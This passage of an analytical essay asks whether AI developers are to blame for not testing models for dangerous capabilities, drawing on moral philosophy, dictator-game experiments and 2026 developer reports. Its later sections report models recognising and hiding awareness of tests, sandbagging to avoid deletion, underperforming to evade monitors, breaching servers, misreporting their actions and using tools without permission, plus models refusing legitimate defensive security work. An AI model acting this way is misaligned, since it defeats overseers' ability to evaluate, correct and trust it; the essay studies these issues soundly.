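"No mention" is weaker evidence than it may look. The Future of Life Institute relied mostly on public documents, and it acknowledges that this makes poor transparency hard to tell from poor practice. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral may have run tests and not disclosed them. They could have said so in the institute's survey, but none of them returned it. A company can report that it tested whether its models could help with biological weapons, and what it concluded, without publishing the questions, as four of the nine did, so fear of spreading dangerous details would not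 explain the silence. However, a company may also ignore a survey because it dislikes the organisation that sent it.

Published policies are similarly divided. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do about them. By then, twenty companies had agreed to publish one. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai were not among the twelve. The twelve frameworks also differ in the dangers they cover. Cohere's, for example, deals with malware and illegal discrimination rather than biological weapons.

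Mistral has disclosed more since the index came out. Before publishing the weights of Large 4 in October 2026, it gave cybersecurity specialists, vetted partners and state authorities access to a version with fewer restrictions so they could probe it for problems. It reported that the model solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. It also reported that the released model refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it had measured among open models.

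So the table is out of date about Mistral and hacking. But skill at finding flaws in software is weak evidence of whether a model can help someone grow a virus, so these results cannot replace biological tests. Refusal rates are also less reassuring for an open model than for a closed one, because they measure how the model behaves as released, and anyone who downloads an open model can try to retrain it to stop refusing.

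### Developers' reasons for not testing

Some developers doubt that the extreme risks are real. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mistral's leaders consistently play them down. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has called the American debate about AI safety a cover for rivals' "negligence". But in November Mistral joined OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft in signing the Paris Call, an appeal by the French president that commits them to shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a French safety group as saying that the appeal lacks teeth.

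There are decent grounds for doubting that AI developers have a duty to test for dangerous capabilities. Making a biological weapon takes practical skill that written tests hardly measure, and Google DeepMind itself calls the gap between such tests and real-world risk an open question. Companies that sell closed models also profit if people believe that powerful models are too dangerous to give away.

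Testing is worthwhile unless a developer is extremely confident that a model is harmless. Suppose a set of tests costs $1 million and catches 80% of dangerous models, and that catching one prevents $10 billion of harm. The tests are then worth their cost if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1 in 8,000. If the tests also wrongly flag 5% of harmless models, and each false alarm costs $20 million in delay, the expected cost rises by about $1 million and the break-even chance rises to about 1 in 4,000. On these invented figures, a developer who thinks danger very unlikely, at 1 in 1,000, should still test, though one who puts the chance at 1 in 100,000 need not.

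Clifford would ask how a developer came to be so sure that its model has no dangerous capabilities. If it tested its last three models thoroughly and found none, it has reason for some confidence about a similar fourth. Its rivals' commercial motives give it no such reason, because they are not evidence about what its own model can do.

Other developers leave the matter to regulators. The institute's reviewers criticised Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek for this and called it "complete passivity". That seems harsh as a judgement on the companies' motives, because a government can bind every competitor at once, may have secret intelligence about weapons, and has a better claim than any company to decide how much risk a society should run. The institute notes that Chinese companies respond to official rules and even to drafts of rules, and that this may partly explain why they make few voluntary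 pledges. But it found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addressed these extreme risks, so leaving the matter to the regulator at the time meant that perhaps nobody would look for them.

Developers can more reasonably defer to regulators about how much risk to accept than about what the risk is. A harbour authority may set the standard for a seaworthy hull, but the owner of a rotten ship cannot say that finding the rot was the authority's job. Regulators also need to know what AI models can do in order to write sensible rules, and before a release they have to get that information from the developers or with their help.

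A third defence puts the responsibility on users. Mistral presents Large 4 as a way for organisations to do advanced security work "under their own policies", and the institute says that Mistral's defence business disclaims responsibility for how customers deploy its systems. A murderer is indeed more to blame than whoever sold him the poison, and developers who try to prevent every misuse get in the way of legitimate work. After the breach in July, Hugging Face's staff tried to use Anthropic's models in their response. The models refused much of the work because it resembled hacking, so the staff switched to an open model from Z.ai.

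That incident is a good argument for making some capable models available to defenders, but it does not justify ignorance about what those models can do. In Rosen's example, the chemist who supplies Dorfman could say that only a poisoner is to blame for a poisoning, but he would still have to know which of his jars contained arsenic. Customers cannot take responsibility for a danger that nobody has told them about. An attacker's victims are in an even worse position, since they usually have no say in who gets the model.

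Makers of small or open models may say that they add little risk, because anyone who wants dangerous help can get it from a stronger model or a library. This is often true of very small models. Someone who adapts a weak model to sort invoices has no duty to have a panel of virologists test it, and can reasonably rely on tests in which larger models did worse than expected at dangerous tasks. A developer's duty to test should grow with the model's abilities and the number of people who could use it.

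This argument is less convincing for large open models. On a general test of coding agents, Mistral's Large 4 scored 41% and Anthropic's closed Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. But on a test that requires reproducing a real software vulnerability and then patching it, Mistral reports 82% for the preview of Large 4, the highest score of any model, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused. Mistral advertises this ability as useful to defenders, and it may well be. But an attacker would care more about what a model is willing to do than about how capable it is, so a weaker model that complies can add more risk than a stronger one that refuses.

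Whether a model "adds little" also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success without AI, and six companies release models in turn, each raising the chance by one percentage point. The sixth model adds one point compared with the fifth, but six points compared with a world without AI. If every company compared its model only with the previous one, none would reach a limit of three points. According to METR, OpenAI's framework avoids this problem for biological and chemical threats by using the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Whichever baseline a developer prefers, it can only know how much its model adds by testing it.

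### Anna, Beth and Carol as developers

Few large developers can still claim to be like Beth, who never thought about her boiler. The Future of Life Institute gave even the four companies without a safety framework some credit for signing safety commitments, and a company that signs one can hardly say it never thought about possible dangers. A start-up that adapts somebody else's model for a narrow purpose might not have thought about them. As with Beth, whether it is to blame would then depend on why it hadn't.

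A developer is in Anna's position if it has reason to suspect that its model has dangerous capabilities, could test it, and does not because a bad result would delay the launch. Once Meta and OpenAI had published test results reporting high biological capability in their models, developers of similarly capable models had reason to suspect their own, much as Samuel could be expected to know about the potato farms once the boycott had made the news. Developers of weaker models had less reason to suspect theirs.

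This does not show that Mistral, DeepSeek or Alibaba was willfully ignorant. To show that, an outsider would need to know that the company had not tested in private, what its staff suspected, and why they did not investigate. On Lynch's definition, the model would also have to be dangerous. The public record does not establish any of this, but it does justify asking the companies.

A developer resembles Carol if it tests its model in a way that is unlikely to find much, for instance by questioning only the ordinary version, which refuses to answer, and recording that the model cannot help. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all describe using versions with refusals removed or reduced in at least some tests. But one reviewer said xAI's tests had "gaping holes", including weak elicitation and no data on AI research. Those holes could be due to carelessness or an honest mistake about what was necessary.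 If they appear release after release, an honest mistake becomes harder to believe, and Sarch's argument about people who repeatedly and recklessly keep themselves ignorant starts to apply.

A developer's board may also be in the same position as the housing association's board if it decides whether to release a model without hearing that an engineer thinks the model's virology capabilities are dangerous. The institute found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy, so outsiders cannot see how such a warning would reach the board at most of these companies. If managers have discouraged such warnings, the board's ignorance should not excuse the company.

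### Models that nobody fully understands

All this assumes that somebody is responsible for what a model does. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that this may not be true of machines that learn. We normally hold a manufacturer responsible for what its machine does because the manufacturer can predict and control it. But a learning machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, which neither the manufacturer nor the operator can fully foresee. Matthias concluded that it would be unfair to blame either of them, and that society must give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

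If he is right, a developer might seem better off the less it understands its models. Maximilian Kiener replies, in *AI and Responsibility: No Gap, but Abundance*, that many people are responsible when AI causes harm, and that the difficulty lies in dealing with so many of them in practice. If a model helps someone make a weapon, the attacker is responsible, but so perhaps are the developer, the company that hosted the model and an official who ignored a warning. Each can point to the others, which may make it look as if nobody is responsible. Assigning specific duties to specific people helps, and testing before release falls most naturally to the developer because nobody else can do it without the developer's permission.

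Opacity also prevents less knowledge than Matthias's argument requires. A landlord can test her boiler for carbon monoxide without understanding the chemistry of combustion. Similarly, a developer may be able to check whether a model's answer about viruses is right without knowing how the model produced it. The less a developer can predict from theory, the more it needs to find out by experiment. A developer that says nobody can know in advance what its models will do has also more or less admitted to the kind of awareness that Rosen and Zimmerman require for blame.

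Even careful tests will miss some harms because nobody thought of the danger or knew how to look for it. A developer that had made a serious effort might not be to blame for those. In an earlier paper, *Can We Bridge AI's Responsibility Gap at Will?* (2022), Kiener suggests that even if responsibility gaps are real, people can choose to make themselves answerable for harm that AI causes, before or after it happens. He distinguishes this from accepting blame and punishment in advance. A developer could make such a commitment about dangers it was unable to find. The commitment would be a poor substitute for testing, because a company that had never looked for dangers could explain very little to the victims.

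## Experiments on why people avoid information and how others judge them

Outsiders rarely know why a landlord never had a boiler checked, or why a company never tested its model. Anyone who bases blame on a lack of concern for others needs to know the motive, which could be greed, fear or laziness. Economists have studied these motives with a game in which people can find out for free whether they are about to hurt a stranger. Psychologists have studied how onlookers judge people who choose not to find out.

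### The hidden-payoff game

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, adapted the dictator game, in which one player, the dictator, decides how much money both players get. Players never learned whom they were paired with. In the baseline condition, the dictator chose between option A, which paid her $6 and the other player $1, and option B, which paid them $5 each. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, reports that 74% of dictators chose B.

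In the other condition, the dictator knew what she would get but not what the other player would get. Two sets of payoffs were equally likely:

| | Dictator | Other player, if interests conflict | Other player, if interests align |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Option A** | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| **Option B** | $5 | $5 | $1 |

The dictator could click a button to see, for free, which set of payoffs applied. Even so, 44% did not click, and 86% of those chose A. *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas* (Grossman and van der Weele, 2013) groups the dictators who stayed ignorant with those who looked, saw a conflict and took the $6 anyway. Together they made up 53%, so the share who acted like a fair person fell from 74% to 47%.

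A dictator who clicks and then does what is best for the other player gets $5.50 on average, and the other player gets $5. If she takes A without clicking, she gets $6 and he gets $3 on average. Not clicking therefore earns her 50 cents more and costs him $2. The insured shipowner was in much the same position, since an inspection could hurt him only by leading him to do the right thing.

Choosing B without clicking also gives the other player $3 on average, so it is no kinder to him than choosing A. Spiekermann mentions that some dictators may think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help. That would be a reasonable defence of choosing A in ignorance, but not of staying ignorant. Spiekermann himself holds that people are obliged to look for evidence when it is easy to get and would let a well-meaning person do better.

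Later research supports the basic result. Larson and Capra (2009) confirmed it in a double-blind experiment, reported in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*. *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023) was the first meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results. It covered 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, from 22 published studies according to IFLScience. Forty per cent of participants avoided the information, and altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points less common when participants could avoid the information than when the experimenters provided it.

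A rough estimate from these figures is that about 16 of every 40 people who stayed ignorant acted selfishly but would have been generous if told the facts. This assumes that being told makes no difference to anyone who would have looked anyway. The other 24 would have been selfish either way or were generous without looking. Luban would call the first 16 people ostriches and consider them less culpable than people who knowingly do the same thing.

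*Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) found that the share of people who avoid information also varied, from 16% to 73% across 14 studies that used versions of the original game. People look more often when information is cheaper or fairness costs them less, which explains some of the variation, but some is still unexplained.

### Protecting a good opinion of oneself

The dictators can't have been protecting their reputations, because the other player never learned whether they had clicked. Grossman and van der Weele propose that they were protecting their opinion of themselves. In their model, a person weighs up

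*a* × (*θ* × *W* − *c*) − *k* × *I* + *μ* × (her estimate of her own *θ*).

Here *a* is 1 if she makes the sacrifice and 0 if not, *c* is how much she gives up by making it, and *W* is how much the sacrifice helps the other person. *θ* is how much she cares about others. *I* is 1 if she looks, and *k* is how much she gives up by looking. *μ* is how much her self-image matters to her. In the model, people cannot observe their own motives directly and have to infer them from what they do.

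Not looking can protect a player's self-image even though she knows she chose not to look. If she looks, sees that the other player will suffer and takes the money, she has to class herself with the completely selfish. If she doesn't look, she belongs to a mixed group that includes many people who care somewhat about others. That is less flattering than being generous, but she gives up no money. Some people in this group would have made the sacrifice had they known, and they avoid the information for exactly that reason.

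The model also predicts sorting, meaning that people who choose to look tend to be more generous to begin with. Grossman and van der Weele cite an experiment in which people could pay to learn whether a recipient was poor and disabled or was a drug addict. Those who paid gave more to a disabled recipient than people who got the information without asking. Because of sorting, the difference between people who look and people who don't can't be attributed entirely to ignorance. The original game showed little sign of sorting, however. Of the dictators who looked and found a conflict, 75% chose fairly, almost the same as in the baseline, possibly because selfish people also look out of curiosity when looking is free.

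In one of two tests of the self-image explanation, Grossman and van der Weele let some dictators find out which set of payoffs applied before choosing, as in the original game, and 54% stayed ignorant. Others first had to say what they would do under each set of payoffs, and could find out which one applied only afterwards. By then the information was useless for the decision, but only 26% stayed ignorant. People who wanted the information in order to choose well would have looked more often when they could still use it. Laziness doesn't easily explain the difference, because looking took one click in both groups.

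In the other experiment, dictators had to pay €0.50 to stay ignorant, and 12% did. With only about 33 dictators, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 28%. Still, laziness seems unlikely to explain why anyone would pay to avoid information.

### Laziness and inattention

Some people avoid information to protect their self-image, but not necessarily most. To separate this motive from others, Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, used a control condition in which the dictator's payoff went to a third person. She could look and then do whatever seemed fair without losing any money, so she had no self-image reason not to look.

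Among students playing for the original amounts, 62% avoided the information when their own money was at stake, and 41% still avoided it when it was not. The 21-point difference suggests that self-image explains about a third of the avoidance. In three online studies with payoffs a tenth as large, the share was between 19% and 24%. Exley and Kessler regard these figures as upper limits.

Exley and Kessler then tried to explain the rest. Some people seemed to dislike having to choose between two strangers, or to fear learning bad news, but this accounted for only about 10 percentage points. The layout of the choice made a bigger difference. With payoffs that involved no conflict, 47% of dictators avoided the information when they could skip straight to A or B, compared with 25% when they first had to say whether they wanted to look. Exley and Kessler suggest that confusion, inattention and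 laziness explain the difference. Grossman's *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* (2014) had found a similar effect in the original game. When dictators had to click to become informed, 45% stayed ignorant, compared with 25% when they had to click either way and 3% when they had to click to remain ignorant.

This counts against the view that greed or self-deception explains most avoidance, but it doesn't clearly show that the avoiders cared enough about the other player. When Exley and Kessler told people the payoffs in the version without a conflict, 92% chose what was better for the other player. So most people cared enough to help when they knew the payoffs, but many did not care enough to open another screen to see them. Those who ground blame in a lack of concern would blame a landlord who treated her boiler that way. But the online participants who skipped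 the screen were risking 40 cents of a stranger's money, and many of them would presumably take more trouble over a stranger's life.

Avoidance can have a good motive. Grossman and Hua describe studies in which some people avoided learning the payoffs to commit themselves to the generous option, as someone might agree to help a friend before asking how long it will take. This behavior seems rare, and small changes to the experiment often make it disappear.

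### Punishing people who did not look

Ignorance also affects how other people treat the dictator. Bartling, Engl and Weber, in *Does Willful Ignorance Deflect Punishment?* (2013), added a third player who saw what the dictator had done and how the payoffs turned out, and could then punish her. When the outcome was unfair, third players punished dictators less if they had chosen not to look than if they had looked and done the same thing. But they also punished dictators for staying ignorant, whatever the outcome.

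Like Clifford, who thought the shipowner just as guilty if the ship arrived safely, the third players held ignorance against a dictator even when nobody suffered from it. But they did not treat ignorance as equivalent to knowledge. In Grossman and van der Weele's experiment, the recipients likewise rated a selfish choice as less antisocial if the dictator had made it without looking. A person who expects others to judge her can therefore gain by not looking, if the outcome is likely enough to be bad.

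### What onlookers infer

Kirfel, Bunk and colleagues (2023), in *Father, don't forgive them, for they could have known what they're doing*, asked why people judge deliberate ignorance more harshly than ordinary ignorance. They had 201 participants read stories about chief executives. In one, Taylor must decide whether to sell a profitable new fertiliser that might harm wildlife. A study has shown that it does harm wildlife. Taylor reads a research report that either gives this finding, omits the study, or mentions the study without its result. In the last case, Taylor either looks the study up or decides not to. In every version, Taylor approves the fertiliser and animals die.

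Participants rated from 0 to 10 how responsible Taylor was and how likely Taylor had thought the harm was. The published estimates imply these averages:

| | Responsible for the harm | Thought the harm likely |
|---|---|---|
| Report left out the study | 6.2 | 2.4 |
| Taylor chose not to look it up | 7.9 | 4.0 |
| Report gave the finding | 9.4 | 8.7 |
| Taylor looked it up | 9.4 | 8.8 |

People evidently suspected that a Taylor who did not look had some idea of the answer. To find out whether this explained the harsher judgement, the researchers repeated the experiment with 395 new participants and told them how likely Taylor thought the harm was. The gap in judged responsibility between the two kinds of ignorance shrank from about 1.7 points to about 0.9 but did not disappear. Whether Taylor put the chance of harm at 20% or 50% also made no clear difference, which is surprising if people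 blame the willfully ignorant mainly for suspecting harm.

When Taylor had chosen not to look, participants also thought it more likely that Taylor would have sold the fertiliser even with full knowledge. In a third experiment, the researchers told participants what Taylor would have done, and the gap shrank further. So ordinary people seem to apply something like Luban's test, although they have to guess what the person would have done.

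In *A framework for blaming willful ignorance*, Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2025) combine these results with others and propose that onlookers draw three kinds of inference: what the person already believed, what she would have done had she known, and what sort of person she is. They support the third with a study in which people predicted how various defendants would divide money with someone else. Participants expected defendants who had suspected nothing to share equally and willfully ignorant ones to keep more than half. In another study, people assigned less blame when information had been expensive to get, presumably because the cost was an innocent reason not to get it.

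The inference about what a person would have done is the shakiest. In Kirfel and colleagues' explanation, onlookers reason that information is worth having only if it might change a decision, so someone who turns it down had probably made up her mind. But in Grossman and van der Weele's model, some people turn information down because it *would* change their decision. Both kinds of people exist, and onlookers cannot easily tell which kind they are judging. If sorting occurs, onlookers are right that people who avoid information are on average more selfish than people who merely lack it. But the meta-analysis suggests that perhaps two in five of those who avoid it would have acted well if told.

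These findings also describe how people assign blame, which may not be how they should. Participants rated Taylor's responsibility at 6.2 even when the report had left out the study, which seems harsh. They may have meant partly that Taylor made the decision and that it killed the animals, rather than that Taylor deserved blame. Similarly, people punish willful ignorance less than knowledge, but this doesn't prove that willful ignorance is less culpable, since they may be lenient about something they do themselves.

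### From dictators to companies

In most of these experiments, one person makes one anonymous decision over a few dollars. Larger stakes could make people avoid information more or less. A landlord has much more reason than a player in a dictator game to fear what she might learn, but also to pay attention, because her tenant could die.

These findings are harder to apply to companies than to individuals. In 2018, after Facebook said it had not known that the firm Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained its users' data, Senator Richard Blumenthal told its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that this was "in effect willful blindness". A company has no self-image in the sense of Grossman and van der Weele's model, though its managers do. One employee may have avoided a question out of fear for his job, another may not have noticed it, and a third may have asked and received no answer. Inattention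 is also a weaker excuse for a company than for someone rushing through an online study, because a company can pay people to watch for risks. The Taylor stories are of limited help because they concern how the public judges an executive, not how executives behave.

For organisations, the most suggestive result is probably Grossman's fall from 45% to 3% in the share of dictators who stayed ignorant. Many organisations check for a danger only if somebody asks, and that was the arrangement under which the most dictators stayed ignorant. A board could reverse it by requiring a check before every launch unless a named manager signs a decision to skip it. It is unclear whether that would work as well on managers whose bonuses depend on the launch, because they stand to lose a lot more than a dollar.

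## Whether testing AI models finds dangers and changes what developers do

A board that requires a check before every launch also needs the check to work and managers to act on a bad result. Neuroblastoma screening found many tumours but didn't reduce deaths, so knowing that a developer runs tests doesn't show that the tests prevent harm. If people have a duty to screen only when someone can act on the findings, the case for dangerous-capability evaluations depends on how often they detect a danger when one exists and what developers do in response.

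### What a pass and a fail prove

These tests check whether a model can do something dangerous, and a success is more conclusive than a failure. If a tester tells a model to break into a copy of a company's network and it does, the tester knows that it can break into such a network, even if it fails in later tests. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, but the tester may instead have worded the task badly, allowed too little time, left out a tool that a real attacker would have, or used a version that refuses such requests. The model may even have failed on purpose.

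Passes can also be misleading, mainly because a model may have seen the answers in its training data. OpenAI worried about this when GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unknown flaws, which it is very unlikely to have memorised.

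A test that finds no danger is more reassuring if the tester looked hard. Suppose 10% of models have some dangerous ability, and a test never flags a harmless model. If the test catches 90% of the dangerous models, a model it doesn't flag has only about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If it catches 20% of them, the chance is still about 8%, barely lower than before the test. A developer that reports finding nothing therefore tells outsiders very little unless it also explains how it looked.

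### How late a discovery can come

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, built a mathematical model of how long a danger can go unnoticed. In the model, each AI system has a true level of danger from 0 to 10, which testers cannot observe and which rises as developers build better systems. The testers use tests for different levels of danger, and their estimate is the highest level detected so far. The model's tests never raise false alarms, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

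Now suppose that the testers want to know when a system crosses some threshold. If their tests have the same sensitivity, *k*, at every level, the chance that they still haven't noticed when the true level is *d* above the threshold is

exp(−*k* × *d*).

If sensitivity varies, they add it up over all the levels between the threshold and the true level, and use the total in place of *k* × *d*.

In one worked case, Bova and colleagues set the threshold at level 5 and have the true level rise by 1 with each step in time. They compare a good set of tests with one a quarter as sensitive, and their results imply values of 2 and 0.5 for *k*. One step after the true level crosses the threshold, there is a 14% chance that the good tests have missed the crossing and a 61% chance that the weaker ones have. When the tests do detect it, the good ones are half a step late on average and the weaker ones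 a step and a half. If each step were a new system and a new one arrived every four months, those delays would be two and six months.

In this case, the weaker tests have less than a 10% chance of missing the crossing altogether before the danger reaches the top of the scale, because they cover every level equally. If there are few tests for levels above 6, so that sensitivity there falls to 0.1, that chance rises to exp(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or about 41%. Putting most of the effort into the levels above 6 leaves almost no tests just past the threshold, so testers discover the crossing about a step later than with even coverage. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing the effort between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers.

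The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the sensitivity of real tests this way. Dangers also do not fall on a single scale, since a model may be very good at hacking and poor at biology. Still, the calculation shows why a developer must build a test for dangerous models before one exists.

### Tests that the best models have outgrown

Testers are already running short of tests that are hard enough for the most capable models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has built simulated cyberattacks, one of which takes 32 steps and ends with control of a whole network. The Decoder reports that a new version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos was the first model to complete all of them. No earlier model had solved the simulation of an industrial control system. The new version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, and at that rate a tester who tried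 only once would have had a 70% chance of recording a failure.

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. It still warns of danger, but it can't distinguish a model that only just reaches the top score from a much more capable one. AISI is building harder simulations with active defences to address this, and OpenAI made a new version of ExploitBench for a similar reason.

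Tests of biological risk are harder to fix. Anthropic (2026) said in February that its models now pass most of the biology tests its staff can run quickly. It can therefore no longer make a strong case that a model's risk is low, but passing these tests does not prove that the risk is high either. A large laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results, partly because such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. The neuroblastoma studies also took years, but the tumours did not get more dangerous in the meantime.

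### Models that suspect a test

An AI model may pick up clues that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. This matters most in alignment evaluations, where testers want to know how the model tends to behave. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor.

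If a model suspected it was being tested in 80% of tests but only 5% of real tasks, its good behaviour in the tests would be poor evidence of how it behaves in real tasks. A model that also had this suspicion in nearly all its ordinary work could not use it to distinguish tests from real tasks. Even when a model recognises a test, that does not prove it behaved differently in it.

Testers cannot rely on models to mention when they suspect they are being tested. Opus 4.6 disclosed awareness of being evaluated in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11% for its predecessor.

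Suspicion is less of a problem for tests of dangerous capabilities, because a model would have to fail deliberately to mislead the testers, which specialists call sandbagging. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform in tests without them noticing. This shows that Astra can sandbag, but not that it does so on its own initiative. A failed test is now weaker evidence that such a model lacks a dangerous capability.

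The same doubt applies to some of OpenAI's best results. After its models breached Hugging Face's servers in July, OpenAI built "honeypot" tests that tempt a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Either Astra is much better behaved or it is better at recognising a honeypot. OpenAI also ran a simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, and Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. This smaller improvement is more convincing because the tasks look like ordinary work.

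In the AISI technical report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at hiding their awareness of tests.

### What OpenAI did with its results

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the fullest public record of a developer acting on test results. On 6 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests, the company concluded it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical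 cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra was Critical. In tests run by experts, Astra had built an attack that ran commands on a computer when its browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

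OpenAI released Astra with several safeguards. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced security work, with access for other defenders to follow. Automatic monitors check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop it if it seems to be doing something unauthorised. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more firmly. In tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, it refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. This is a big improvement, but at this rate an attacker who made five independent attempts would have more than a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once, so preventing misuse still depends heavily on the other safeguards.

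OpenAI clearly acted on the finding, delaying the model and restricting its use in ways it would hardly have chosen after a clean result. Some of the delay had a separate cause, since OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI did far better than Clifford's shipowner, who never had his ship inspected. But it also decided for itself that the safeguards were good enough, and the people at risk might still want a second opinion.

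Later that month OpenAI went further and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch within days or weeks. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a *Wall Street Journal* report, Zeff (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that it was less honest about what it had or hadn't done and more likely to press ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

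These problems showed up in alignment tests, not in tests of dangerous capabilities. So OpenAI released a model that it considered extremely capable of cyberattacks, and held back a later one because it did not behave reliably. That may be reasonable, since safeguards can keep a dangerous ability from most users, while a model that gives false reports of its own actions is harder to supervise. But customers also dislike software that gives them false reports about its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to cancel the later model. The delay to GPT-6 Astra is better evidence that a developer will accept a setback to protect strangers, because most victims of a cyberattack would not be OpenAI's customers.

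Two decisions by one company can't show how often developers act on bad results, since a company that ignored such results would be unlikely to announce it. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the cancellation but said that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem. The complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli found it odd that anyone was debating the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Both researchers' comments appear in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*.

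### Promises to pause

Outsiders could rely more on a promise made before a test than on a decision made after it. Several developers once promised to stop if their models became too dangerous. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, some by making the pledge depend on what competitors do. The institute campaigns for strong action on AI risk, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that several of the institute's reviewers share its concerns. But more sympathetic observers agree with its account of Anthropic's change, at least.

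Anthropic used to promise in its policy that it would pause development and release if a model was about to reach a new level of danger before the matching safeguards were ready. The February 2026 version drops this commitment. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the promise had always been weaker than it sounded, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and added regular public reports on the overall risk from its models. Its main argument for the change is that if it stopped while others carried on, less careful developers would take the lead.

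Its other argument bears directly on deliberate ignorance. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it, just as the landlord has a reason to avoid the technician. Suppose a developer with a strict promise admits to a crossing in only 3 cases out of 10 but pauses each time it does, while one with a looser promise admits to 9 out of 10 and takes adequate measures in half of those. The looser promise then protects people in 45% of cases and the strict one in 30%.

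Nobody knows the real figures. Another way to remove the temptation is to have outsiders decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. The developer could then keep a strict promise without judging its own model. Under the February policy, outside experts review Anthropic's risk reports only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund still came to think that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep, though they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

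A few months after weakening its promises, OpenAI still delayed one model and cancelled another. This is mildly encouraging, but it also means outsiders cannot predict a developer's next decision from its published policies.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. According to these sources, many employees no longer believe that the most powerful unreleased models can be released safely, and some want to stop training new ones. Employees who knew what release would mean told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

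Anonymous sources who talk to a reporter may be more worried than their colleagues. The companies had not released these models at the time of the report, as one would hope if their tests matter. But Anthropic's spokesperson conceded that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the models that broke into Hugging Face were unreleased. If staff already think a model is dangerous, withholding it from the public is only part of an adequate response.

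### Whether weak tests remove the duty

Someone might conclude that developers have no duty to run such poor tests. Wilson and Jungner's principles require a suitable test before a health service screens anyone, and a test that often misses the danger can do harm by reassuring people. Testing has also caused incidents, some serious enough that UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes.

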